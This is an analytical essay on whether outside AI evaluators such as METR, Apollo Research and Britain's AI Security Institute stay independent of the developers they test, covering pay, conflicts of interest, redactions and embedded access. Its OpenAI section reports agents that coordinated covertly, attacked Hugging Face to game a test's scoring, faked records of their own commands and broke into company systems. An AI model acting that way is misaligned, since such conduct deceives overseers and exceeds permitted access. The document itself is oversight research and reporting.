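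Pay is an obvious obstacle. Most offers for the monitoring team fall between £65,000 and £145,000. The top figure combines a base salary of £74,605 with a technical allowance of £70,395, and the institute also pays about £21,600 a year into a pension. The New York Times converted £145,000 to about $195,000 and reported that many staff had walked away from multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. A package of $2 million, the minimum for "multimillion", is about ten times the institute's top rate.

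An office in San Francisco saves recruits from having to move, but it doesn't narrow the pay gap, and Bay Area rents would make the lower salary harder to live on. People who accept such a large pay cut presumably care a lot about the work, and some of them will move for it. Davies, an American Harvard graduate, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco. London also has experienced people to recruit because Google DeepMind is there.

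Security vetting would have limited what a team in California could do. The institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles, but the two more common levels of clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest usually requires ten. In its advertisement for the monitoring team, the institute strongly prefers people eligible for the first level. Someone who had spent a career in the Bay Area would often not qualify. The office could have hired such people for less sensitive research, but the most sensitive work would probably have stayed in London.

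### Former colleagues and future employers

Several of the institute's leaders have worked for the companies it tests. Jade Leung led OpenAI's governance team and was the institute's chief technology officer before she became its vice-chair in September 2026 (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Pawan Mudigonda, a research director, came from Google DeepMind. Geoffrey Irving, who was chief scientist until recently, had led teams at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind (*Why I joined AISI*).

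The institute also looks for such ties in less senior staff. Its advertisement for the monitoring team lists "existing relationships with researchers working on control at labs" as highly desirable, alongside relationships in the wider safety community. The institute also wants people who know how developers use their models internally and where the weak points are likely to be, which former employees are the most likely to know.

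There is little sign that these ties have made the institute timid. The New York Times reported that the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. But the published record cannot show whether the institute was equally frank about the most serious gaps.

Future jobs are a stronger temptation than old friendships because of the difference in pay. Take a tester on the top rate who thinks that being agreeable would raise the chance of a $2 million job by ten percentage points. The expected gain in the first year alone would be:

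0.10 × ($2,000,000 − $195,000) = $180,500

That is almost a year's salary. The same sum gives testers an incentive to serve the public by finding faults if developers prefer to hire those who find the most, as some research on bank regulators suggests. Developers can judge a red team's skill fairly easily, which is a reason to expect this incentive for its members. It is less certain for staff who advise on policy or decide what to publish.

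Some staff described the job to The New York Times as a "tour of duty", so they evidently expect to leave. The institute's careers page now lists Irving and Yarin Gal, a research director, as former leaders, but their leaving does not in itself mean they joined a developer. A yearly count of leavers who joined developers would be more informative than individual cases.

British rules restrict such moves without forbidding them. The Civil Service Code bars officials from using their position for private gain and from accepting gifts or hospitality that might reasonably seem to compromise their judgement. The Business Appointment Rules require senior officials to get approval before taking an outside job. Junior officials need approval in some circumstances, such as when they have had official dealings with the new employer. The government can impose a waiting period, or ban the person from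 lobbying it for up to two years. A lobbying ban limits a former official's influence on ministers, but it does little about any leniency a tester showed a future employer before leaving.

Rishi Sunak, who founded the institute as prime minister, became an adviser to Anthropic in October 2025 and said he would give his pay to charity. The committee that vetted former ministers' jobs told him not to lobby the government for Anthropic until two years after he had left office, but he could still advise the company on strategy.

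An existing investment in a developer is easier to deal with, because it can be sold. Hogarth was an early backer of Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined the institute. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and in May 2026 The New York Times reported that it could soon be worth $900 billion. New investors would have diluted his share, but he still gave up a very large gain. The sale ended his financial interest in Anthropic's success, but he would have kept any acquaintances he had made as an investor.

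### The American centre

The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. It is part of the Commerce Department, across the country from OpenAI and Anthropic, but it belongs to the government that regulates those companies. In September 2026, that proved more useful than any British office could have been.

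The centre has also had close ties to developers. Paul Christiano, appointed its head of AI safety in 2024, had run a research team at OpenAI. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, left in February 2025 and joined Anthropic that year. Federal criminal law bars officials from working on a matter that would affect the finances of a company they are negotiating with for a job. It also permanently bars former officials from representing a company to the government over specific matters they handled. Neither rule stops evaluators from joining a developer whose models they have tested.

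The US centre's voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 gave it a formal route to unreleased models, but it lacked the money and stability to use that access fully. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That would pay about 51 people at the top British rate if the centre spent it all on salaries.

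The centre has also struggled to keep a leader. In April 2026 it hired a director who lost the job within days. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST took over as acting director (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). A developer that wants a working relationship with the centre cannot be sure who will be running it in six months.

By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems. Its staff may still have been sharing their findings with the rest of the government, but the public does not benefit from an evaluator's access to a model if the evaluator does not publish what it finds.

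In October 2026 Scale AI, a San Francisco company, published a test called DualChem under a partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The test should help agencies judge the risks of using AI models in chemistry. The partnership gives the centre some of the expertise that Britain had hoped to hire in San Francisco, but Scale has ties to an AI developer, because Meta bought 49% of the company in 2025.

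Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that political appointees could change or tone down findings in deference to the technology industry. Others think the connection could bring the centre more influence, and perhaps more money.

In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials into the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Working there might help them warn the president quickly. But a few weeks earlier Cairncross's office had asked developers to keep their new models from British testers, so the centre's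 officials would be working for someone whose office had tried to limit other evaluators' access.

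## METR and Anthropic: from a shared building to desks inside the company

METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies whether AI developers are on course to lose control of their models. In October 2025 it was reading Anthropic's documents and interviewing its staff. A year later, six METR researchers had company laptops and workspace at Anthropic. METR published criticism of Anthropic during this period, so readers can look for signs that the criticism softened as the two organizations worked more closely together.

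### Friends, donors and a shared building

METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI, and became a separate organisation in December 2023. Beth Barnes, who started the project, had also worked at OpenAI. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes a METR report disclosing that some METR staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR added that it worked from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff.

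At Constellation, METR's researchers could have lunch with people from the companies they assessed, but had no right to look inside those companies. This kind of contact carries the risks of familiarity with only part of the benefit, because company staff may not discuss most of what an evaluator wants to know. It also makes introductions easier, which may matter when access depends on goodwill.

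METR's confidentiality rules are especially important in such a building. METR (2026) sorts confidential information into six levels. At the strictest level, only the researchers doing the work know about an unreleased model or which developer it comes from, and they refer to it by a codename. This protects developers, whose competitors may be sitting nearby, but it also leaves few colleagues able to question a researcher who has become too friendly with a developer.

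METR promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports. Disclosure helps readers decide how far to trust a report, but it doesn't change the friendships between evaluators and developers' staff.

METR runs mostly on donations. METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of the leading developers or at their direction. Its supporters include the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts and Britain's AI Security Institute. METR's *Updates* records commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

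AI companies give METR a significant number of free tokens. Tokens are the chunks of text that a model reads and writes, and developers charge customers by the token. METR has to run a model to test it, so some free use is no more suspicious than a food inspector taking a sample. But METR also uses the free tokens for research and engineering, and it would otherwise have to pay for those tokens.

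As a nonprofit, METR cannot offer recruits shares, which puts it at a disadvantage against what Gyges calls a trillion-dollar business. The British institute has a similar problem. Even so, METR seems to be hiring successfully. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR says it has recruited excellent researchers, some from top PhD programmes, thanks to generous donors and strong interest from candidates. METR wrote the report for its supporters, so it had little reason to dwell on the people who turned it down.

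The $71 million comes to about $2 million for each of the roughly 35 employees METR has reported. METR can probably afford to grow, even though the money also has to pay for projects and may have to last several years. It is less clear whether METR can find enough experts who don't already have close ties to a developer.

### Reviewing Anthropic's reports from outside

Anthropic publishes risk reports, in which it assesses whether its models could cause a catastrophe. In October 2025 METR published a review of one about the risk of sabotage by a model. Anthropic gave METR some internal documents, answered its questions in writing and let it interview key employees.

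In March 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic shared with it in unredacted form (METR, 2026). METR later said the material included five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic could have sent all of this to METR in Berkeley without having its staff work on site.

METR's next review, in May, was harsher. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR found the company's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on an internal survey that was too small and too coarse to reveal much about the risk, and it had counted one missing answer as a "no". With only that evidence, METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion, but it accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests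 of the model.

METR published two versions of the May review. The first assessed the report as METR originally received it, and the second anticipated Anthropic's corrections. METR told readers to rely on the first. Publishing both let readers see what Anthropic planned to change after the criticism, whereas the OCC's bank examiners had to delete drafts of key documents.

METR could evidently be blunt about a company where its staff had friends. By then, someone from METR had also worked inside Anthropic, but only briefly.

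### Three weeks on site

In early 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing part of the software that monitors its AI agents. The researcher found several previously unknown weaknesses, and Anthropic has since fixed some of them. METR (2026) judged that none of the weaknesses severely undermined the main claims in the Opus 4.6 risk report. METR has since done similar work at OpenAI.

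The exercise shows that an outsider with internal access can find faults the developer had missed. It shows less clearly whether the researcher needed to be in the building. The British institute attacks developers' monitors, including some of Anthropic's, from London, and nobody has compared the results of the two approaches.

An Anthropic employee proposed the exercise, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The employee may have been a friend of someone at METR or may only have read METR's work, so the proposal is weak evidence that social ties led to access.

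METR shared the researcher's 26-page report with Anthropic, but only some of METR's own staff received copies, and those were redacted. The company thus knew more about the findings than most of the evaluator's staff did. This is a real drawback because the studies of device inspections and audit partners suggest that a second person's scrutiny is one of the best protections against familiarity. A colleague in Berkeley could hardly tell whether the researcher had gone easy on Anthropic without seeing all the findings.

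### What METR left out to keep companies on board

The *Frontier Risk Report*, which METR published in May 2026, has the most direct evidence of how relationships affected METR's work. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and confidential information about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the companies' AI agents could plausibly start a small operation without permission, but could not make it very hard to shut down.

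The companies had no right to approve the report, but any of them could have withdrawn before approving the release of its information, and METR would not have told the public. They could also redact or anonymise anything that was not already public. METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions.

METR stands by its conclusions, but says that its need for good working relationships affected the terms it offered and its judgement during the project. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant.

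A careful evaluator would drop a claim it couldn't defend, whoever the claim was about. The omissions would be lenient only if METR dropped weak claims more readily when they embarrassed a company than when they flattered it, and nobody can check that without the drafts. But METR's other concessions clearly did favour the companies. A company that disliked how its assessment was going could have left without public embarrassment.

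Except in the three-week exercise, this pressure did not depend on anyone having a desk inside a developer. METR needed the companies' cooperation, as a remote evaluator would have. One reader commented below the summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That was probably true in the spring, but a company that publicly promises to host evaluators gives them some leverage, because the company would look bad if the evaluators walked out.

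### The promise and the October terms

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every leading developer give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and named METR as an example. The evaluators would check that the company followed its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Amodei cited bank supervisors as a precedent and said that Anthropic was committing to the idea immediately, whatever other companies did.

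Amodei's promise extended an existing relationship. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. A Ukrainian news report, Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, sets out the main terms:

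- Anthropic provides the six researchers with laptops, office space and access to internal tools roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams.
- It encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on similar risks.
- METR publishes its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and the company cannot veto them.
- Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture.
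- METR may describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they are justified, provided it does not reveal what they conceal.

Encouraging staff to talk freely is the term most likely to yield soft information. An engineer who treats an evaluator as a colleague may mention a weak safeguard that appears in no document. But if Kwak is right that regulators favour people they see as part of their own group, being treated as a colleague may also make the evaluator more sympathetic to Anthropic, which could make METR less likely to report the faults it finds.

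Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and it has held early talks with Hugging Face. Its other evaluators get less access and narrower publication rights than METR, which limits how far they can check METR's work. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, wants evaluators to have expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Repeatable tests would at least let a second evaluator check a result without relying on METR's impressions of the company.

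Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR seems to meet the financial part of this standard better than the operational part. Its team at Anthropic uses the company's offices, laptops and models, so the assessment could not continue if Anthropic withdrew them. But METR could continue its other work, so it is less dependent than an evaluator that assesses only one developer.

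### What METR found in November

On 5 November 2026, METR published two reports on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters because AI that helps build better AI could make progress too fast for safety work to keep up. METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the project for 11 weeks, or about 1,100 hours at 40 hours a week, and conducted about 15 interviews.

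One report reviewed a section of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators.

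Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its central estimate, but a reader could have taken it to mean 1.2 or 1.5. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR could not have made this criticism from the public report alone, so it is good evidence for the value of access. It is weaker evidence for the value of working inside the company, because Anthropic could have sent METR the private version, as it had done with earlier reports.

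The other report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), made a new estimate. It used a scale that combines many tests of a model's abilities:

acceleration = rate of improvement since October 2025 ÷ rate from March 2024 to October 2025

METR's main result was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Considering its other evidence as well, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on clearly specified tasks. It guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. The new estimate counts progress from every cause, so it does not directly test Anthropic's August claim about AI's contribution.

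Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could have supported the view that progress was steady apart from one sudden jump, but that adding Anthropic's internal models ruled this out. (RSI means recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI.) Outside evaluators who tested only released models might have reached a more reassuring conclusion.

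Mowshowitz also thinks the result surprised METR. Ryan Greenblatt, one of its researchers, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR's view seems to have become more alarming after it looked inside the company, which would be surprising if closeness had made it lenient.

A less flattering explanation is that METR's researchers may have absorbed Amodei's view from the people around them. He had been warning that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. A shared outlook can make an evaluator too worried as well as too relaxed. The measured acceleration is evidence against this explanation, because METR could calculate it without relying on anyone's opinion. But outsiders cannot judge how much the company's opinions influenced the rest of METR's assessment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

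### Leniency or the contract

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could state its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and say whether its findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

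The evidence is missing because of the agreement between METR and Anthropic, and its absence does not show that METR was lenient. The agreement would have required METR researchers who had never met anyone at Anthropic to remove the same passages. METR also announced the redactions at the top of the report, which a lenient evaluator would have been less likely to do.

Leniency is more likely to show up in the conclusions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR also thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, a conclusion that an evaluator eager to please would probably not have written.

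Ajeya Cotra, who also works at METR, read the assessment and Anthropic's safety policy and wrote that the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already, according to Mowshowitz. Cotra's claim went further than the review, but the two may not conflict, because the review was about models from July and Cotra was writing in November, after several more months of progress. The difference therefore doesn't show that the team inside Anthropic had become milder than a colleague who was not on it.

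In May and again in November, METR criticised Anthropic's reasoning or wording but agreed that the risk was low. An impartial evaluator would do this if the risk really was low, but so would an evaluator that was strict about details and reluctant to challenge the conclusion the company cared about most. A case in which METR thinks a model is dangerous and Anthropic does not would be a better test of METR's impartiality.

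The November reports are also a poor test of the October terms, because the project began in August and an earlier agreement presumably applied. METR states that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the reports, which is much broader than the categories the company announced in October. Anthropic's redactions included METR's analysis of bottlenecks that might slow the company's research, which doesn't obviously fall under customer data, legal advice or model architecture. If Anthropic removes similar evidence from METR's next assessment, either the agreed categories are wider than the examples suggest or the company has exceeded them.

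METR's social ties did not cause the redactions, but the redactions make those ties more important, because a reader who cannot check the evidence has to rely on METR's judgement. In a hypothetical example, a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk is high, and METR then calls it low. If an impartial evaluator would wrongly call 10% of high risks low and correctly call 90% of low risks low, the reader should now put the chance of a high risk at about 3%. If a lenient evaluator would wrongly call 40% of high risks low but was equally accurate on low risks, the chance would be 10%.

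### Gyges's case against METR as a check

SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter about AI, argued in September that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic. Gyges's four main complaints were that METR's people are too close to Anthropic, that there are too few of them, that METR's money is not fully independent and that Anthropic can throw METR out. Gyges wrote this before the October terms and the November reports.

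On social ties, Gyges compares METR with an accounting firm. An accountant who had lived with or dated someone at a client would normally have a conflict of interest, and so would a firm whose managers had such ties to the client's managers. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic if it had to meet that standard, and suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly.

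METR could partly answer this objection by choosing staff without close ties for the work at Anthropic. That would not help if their managers had close ties, because managers can influence both a report and the career of the person writing it. An outside review would therefore be useful even if every member of the team was impartial. The reviewers could publish how many people had ties of each kind without naming them.

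The complaint about headcount is less convincing. When JPMorgan suffered its London Whale losses, it had about one resident examiner for every 2,500 employees. Anthropic would need about 15,000 employees for METR's six researchers to be spread as thinly, and Gyges says only that it employs thousands. At about 2,000 hours a year each, six people could work 12,000 hours, roughly half of what supervisors spent at Silicon Valley Bank in the year before it failed. But headcount guarantees little, since the examiners failed to prevent the trouble at either bank.

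Gyges points to financial ties through the free tokens and a chain of donors. Coefficient Giving, a major funder of nonprofit work on AI, gets most of its money from people who have invested in Anthropic. Under its former name, Open Philanthropy, it funded the organisation from which METR emerged. METR has largely cut that tie, but it recently received $10 million from a Coefficient Giving-funded programme at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Several prominent METR employees used to work at Coefficient Giving.

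Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving and RAND had a tacit understanding that the money would reach METR, but acknowledges having no proof. Even if they did, a donor who had invested in Anthropic would not necessarily want a favourable report, since some people invest in a company and also fund critics who might make it safer. Still, METR's ban on donations, as summarised on its website, covers developers' employees but does not mention investors. If the $10 million is part of the $71 million METR recently raised, it makes up about 14%, so METR could probably survive without it.

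Gyges's last objection is that Anthropic has the power to remove METR, and he calls it perhaps the least important. It is arguably the most important, and METR's own account of the *Frontier Risk Report* supports giving it more weight. METR made concessions to keep companies participating when it had hardly any presence inside them. Friendship may have made those concessions easier, but METR would have needed the companies' cooperation anyway.

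### How far the bank comparison holds

Gyges objects most strongly to Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors. The two arrangements differ in several ways:

| | Examiners at a large US bank | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Can the company remove them? | No | Yes |
| Access to information | A legal right, including questioning staff under oath | By agreement, close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff |
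| People | 36 OCC examiners on average in 2018 | 6 |
| Power to require changes | Confidential orders and formal enforcement actions | None, but METR can publish criticism |
| What outsiders can read | Usually only formal enforcement actions | METR's reports, with redactions |

The comparison accurately describes where people sit but is misleading about their authority. Gyges overstates the difference, though, by saying that bank regulators will send employees who do wrong to prison, since examiners usually just tell a bank confidentially to fix a problem.

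METR has a clear advantage over bank examiners because it publishes its findings. It told readers that Anthropic's public statement was less informative than its private one, whereas a bank examiner who noticed something similar would normally have had to keep it secret. Publishing such findings gives customers, journalists and legislators a reason to ask Anthropic about them, though it does not force the company to change anything.

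In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, written in a personal capacity nine days after Gyges's article, Cotra (2026) makes a different argument against treating evaluators as auditors. Cotra says the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Developers do not make standard safety claims that can be clearly confirmed or refuted, and no one has an established method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. An accounting firm with no ties to Anthropic would be more independent than METR, but it would also have no settled standard to apply and would probably have less expertise.

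That weakens Gyges's implied alternative, at least for now, but it also makes METR's ties harder to dismiss. Financial auditors check accounts against detailed rules, which limit how far a friendly auditor can favour a client. METR has to rely much more on its own judgement about what the evidence means. Cotra's answer is to make the evidence public so other researchers can argue about it, but the November redactions prevented that for much of the most important material.

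Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for allowing the investigation and would accept the redactions if there could have been no report without them. But he also supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence. Legislators could then read what METR had read without depending on METR's friendships or Anthropic's permission.

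## OpenAI's on-site assessors

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a cybersecurity test found a way to message one another. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test would score them. OpenAI asked METR to investigate. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR came to OpenAI's offices, along with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, who was under contract to METR. In November, OpenAI announced that it would host four outside organisations for longer assessments.

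### Two days that became six

The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including which models had taken part, how the agents had reasoned and whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) write in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the original plan allowed two days on site. OpenAI then invited the investigators back twice.

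| Visit | What the investigators had | What they could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts of agents' work, then 200 more, and the full message board late on the last day | They were too unsure of the data to draw confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same transcripts, with explanations of how staff had selected them | The transcripts covered only a minority of the attack |
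| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts | They had nearly all the agents that used the board, and some agents had faked parts of their own records |

A report based on the first visit alone would have been unreliable. To test how complete the data were, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to the transcripts they had. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 such messages and traced a quarter. Once the investigators had the larger set, they sampled another 100 messages and traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and six more to a likely author.

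The third visit also changed the answer about concealment. The investigators discovered that agents had faked the results of some of their own commands, so the transcripts recorded things that had not happened. They found at least 96 cases, in about 7% of the transcripts. All were small experiments, but a two-day investigation would probably have missed them.

It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from being in the building. Talking to OpenAI's staff clearly helped. The investigators spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. On the second visit, they learned that staff had chosen the first transcripts by searching for signs of a break-in, which helps explain why so much was missing. An OpenAI researcher also worked with them to check nearly 19 million stored entries outside their own dataset. But the biggest gain came from the extra transcripts, which OpenAI could in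 principle have sent to METR's office.

OpenAI might well have refused to send the transcripts, because they contained the models' unedited reasoning, which the company treats as intellectual property. The investigators quoted more than 100 passages of this reasoning in their private report, and OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version. A developer this careful about quotations might let outsiders read the full transcripts only in its own offices.

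### What stayed out of reach

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model that the investigators could not run. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not access it either. The investigators could read what the agents had done, but could not repeat the test with different instructions to see what changed their behaviour. They also could not search the data on OpenAI's infrastructure themselves. They had to request each dataset, which is hard to do without knowing what exists.

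OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. The scope excluded agents' use of unauthorised message boards during training, which had been going on since May, and their continued break-ins to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and how the behaviour had arisen in training. The investigators worked in OpenAI's offices, but none of their seven questions covered the company's monitoring, which had a gap.

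OpenAI requested that one of the seven questions be whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. It had, because an estimated 30–40% of the target programs were impossible to break into in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. This finding is useful but explains only part of what happened, and the training that produced such persistent cheating was off limits. METR has acknowledged that a full investigation, including the causes in training, could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. It also argues that narrower investigations can give the public basic facts sooner.

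Time was another limit. The largest batch, of 1,196 transcripts, arrived for the last two days. Divided among three people, that makes:

1,196 ÷ (3 × 2) ≈ 200 transcripts per person per day

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, for most of the reading. About 5% of the attacking agents had been copies of the same model. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and it described one deceptive act without making clear that the act was malicious. The investigators could not rule out that it had lied to them. Evaluators can keep their distance from a developer's staff and still depend on the developer's product for much of their analysis.

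METR took no payment, though it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact anything not already public, and the investigators changed emphasis and tone after hearing its comments. As with the *Frontier Risk Report*, they stand by their conclusions but say that METR's need for good relationships with companies affected their judgement while drafting. This time they also worried about discouraging developers from inviting investigators after future accidents.

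### Four agreements in November

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI named the first four in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers; Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model; Transluce, a nonprofit research lab; and METR. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give more of the terms, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes further terms.

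| Evaluator | Team and length | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected released and unreleased models, saved versions from during training, training data, test results, monitoring systems and some staff | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information |
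| Goodfire | Interpretability researchers, in a continuing collaboration | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | The models' internal workings, which it analyses with its own software | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published along the way |
| METR | One training run in the first phase | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward); a further test of monitors is planned | Samples of saved versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI's general terms, with redactions and possible delays |
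| Transluce | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks from early December | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | A report with redactions and nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |

These are much larger projects than the August investigation. If Apollo's six people work full time for four months, at 21 working days a month, they will put in about 500 person-days, compared with 18 for the three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack. They will also see models during training. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind that attack, because the behaviour arose much earlier.

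Goodfire is less clearly an evaluator. OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for its findings, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests Goodfire values its independence, but the chance of another offer still gives its owners a financial reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

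### The rules for working inside OpenAI

OpenAI's protocols provide for a secure workspace on its premises. In Transluce's case, OpenAI supplies devices and a temporary workspace and covers computing costs, but does not pay Transluce. Transluce can use some of its own tests and software alongside OpenAI's.

OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team beforehand, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It has much less reason to reject someone with good friends at OpenAI than someone with ties to a competitor, so somebody else would have to check for those friendships.

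The protocols also cover disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods. Barring evaluators from joining OpenAI's competitors protects its secrets, and Charnock and colleagues list cooling-off periods among the ways to protect a developer's intellectual property. A bar on joining OpenAI itself protects evaluators' independence, because they cannot hope for a job there as soon as the assessment ends. A rule that covered only competitors would do nothing to discourage leniency, and might make OpenAI the most convenient next employer.

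The strictest rules apply to conversations with staff. Apollo can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If anyone else contacts Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so publicly and explain how that limits its conclusions.

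Requiring confirmation makes sense because an employee may be mistaken or out of date, and readers might take a casual remark for the company's official position. But to get a remark confirmed, Apollo has to show it to OpenAI, which may be able to work out who made it. An employee who realises this has a reason to say less.

If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it first raises the issue with its contact at the company. It can then appeal to executives and to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee. The committee will also receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings, so at least some people outside OpenAI's management will see them, though the committee is still part of OpenAI's governance.

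OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unflattering. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect what readers can judge. In *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, Constantin (2026) reported in September that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. A delay makes sense for a weakness that an attacker could use, but for other findings it could mean that the public reads about a model only after OpenAI has moved on to the next one.

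More seriously, Transluce's terms let it publish results only about released models, even though it will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. Under that rule, the August investigators could not have told the public about the model responsible for most of the attack. The Safety and Security Committee would have learned about it, but everyone else would have had to rely on OpenAI's account.

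### Altman's promise and the narrower pilots

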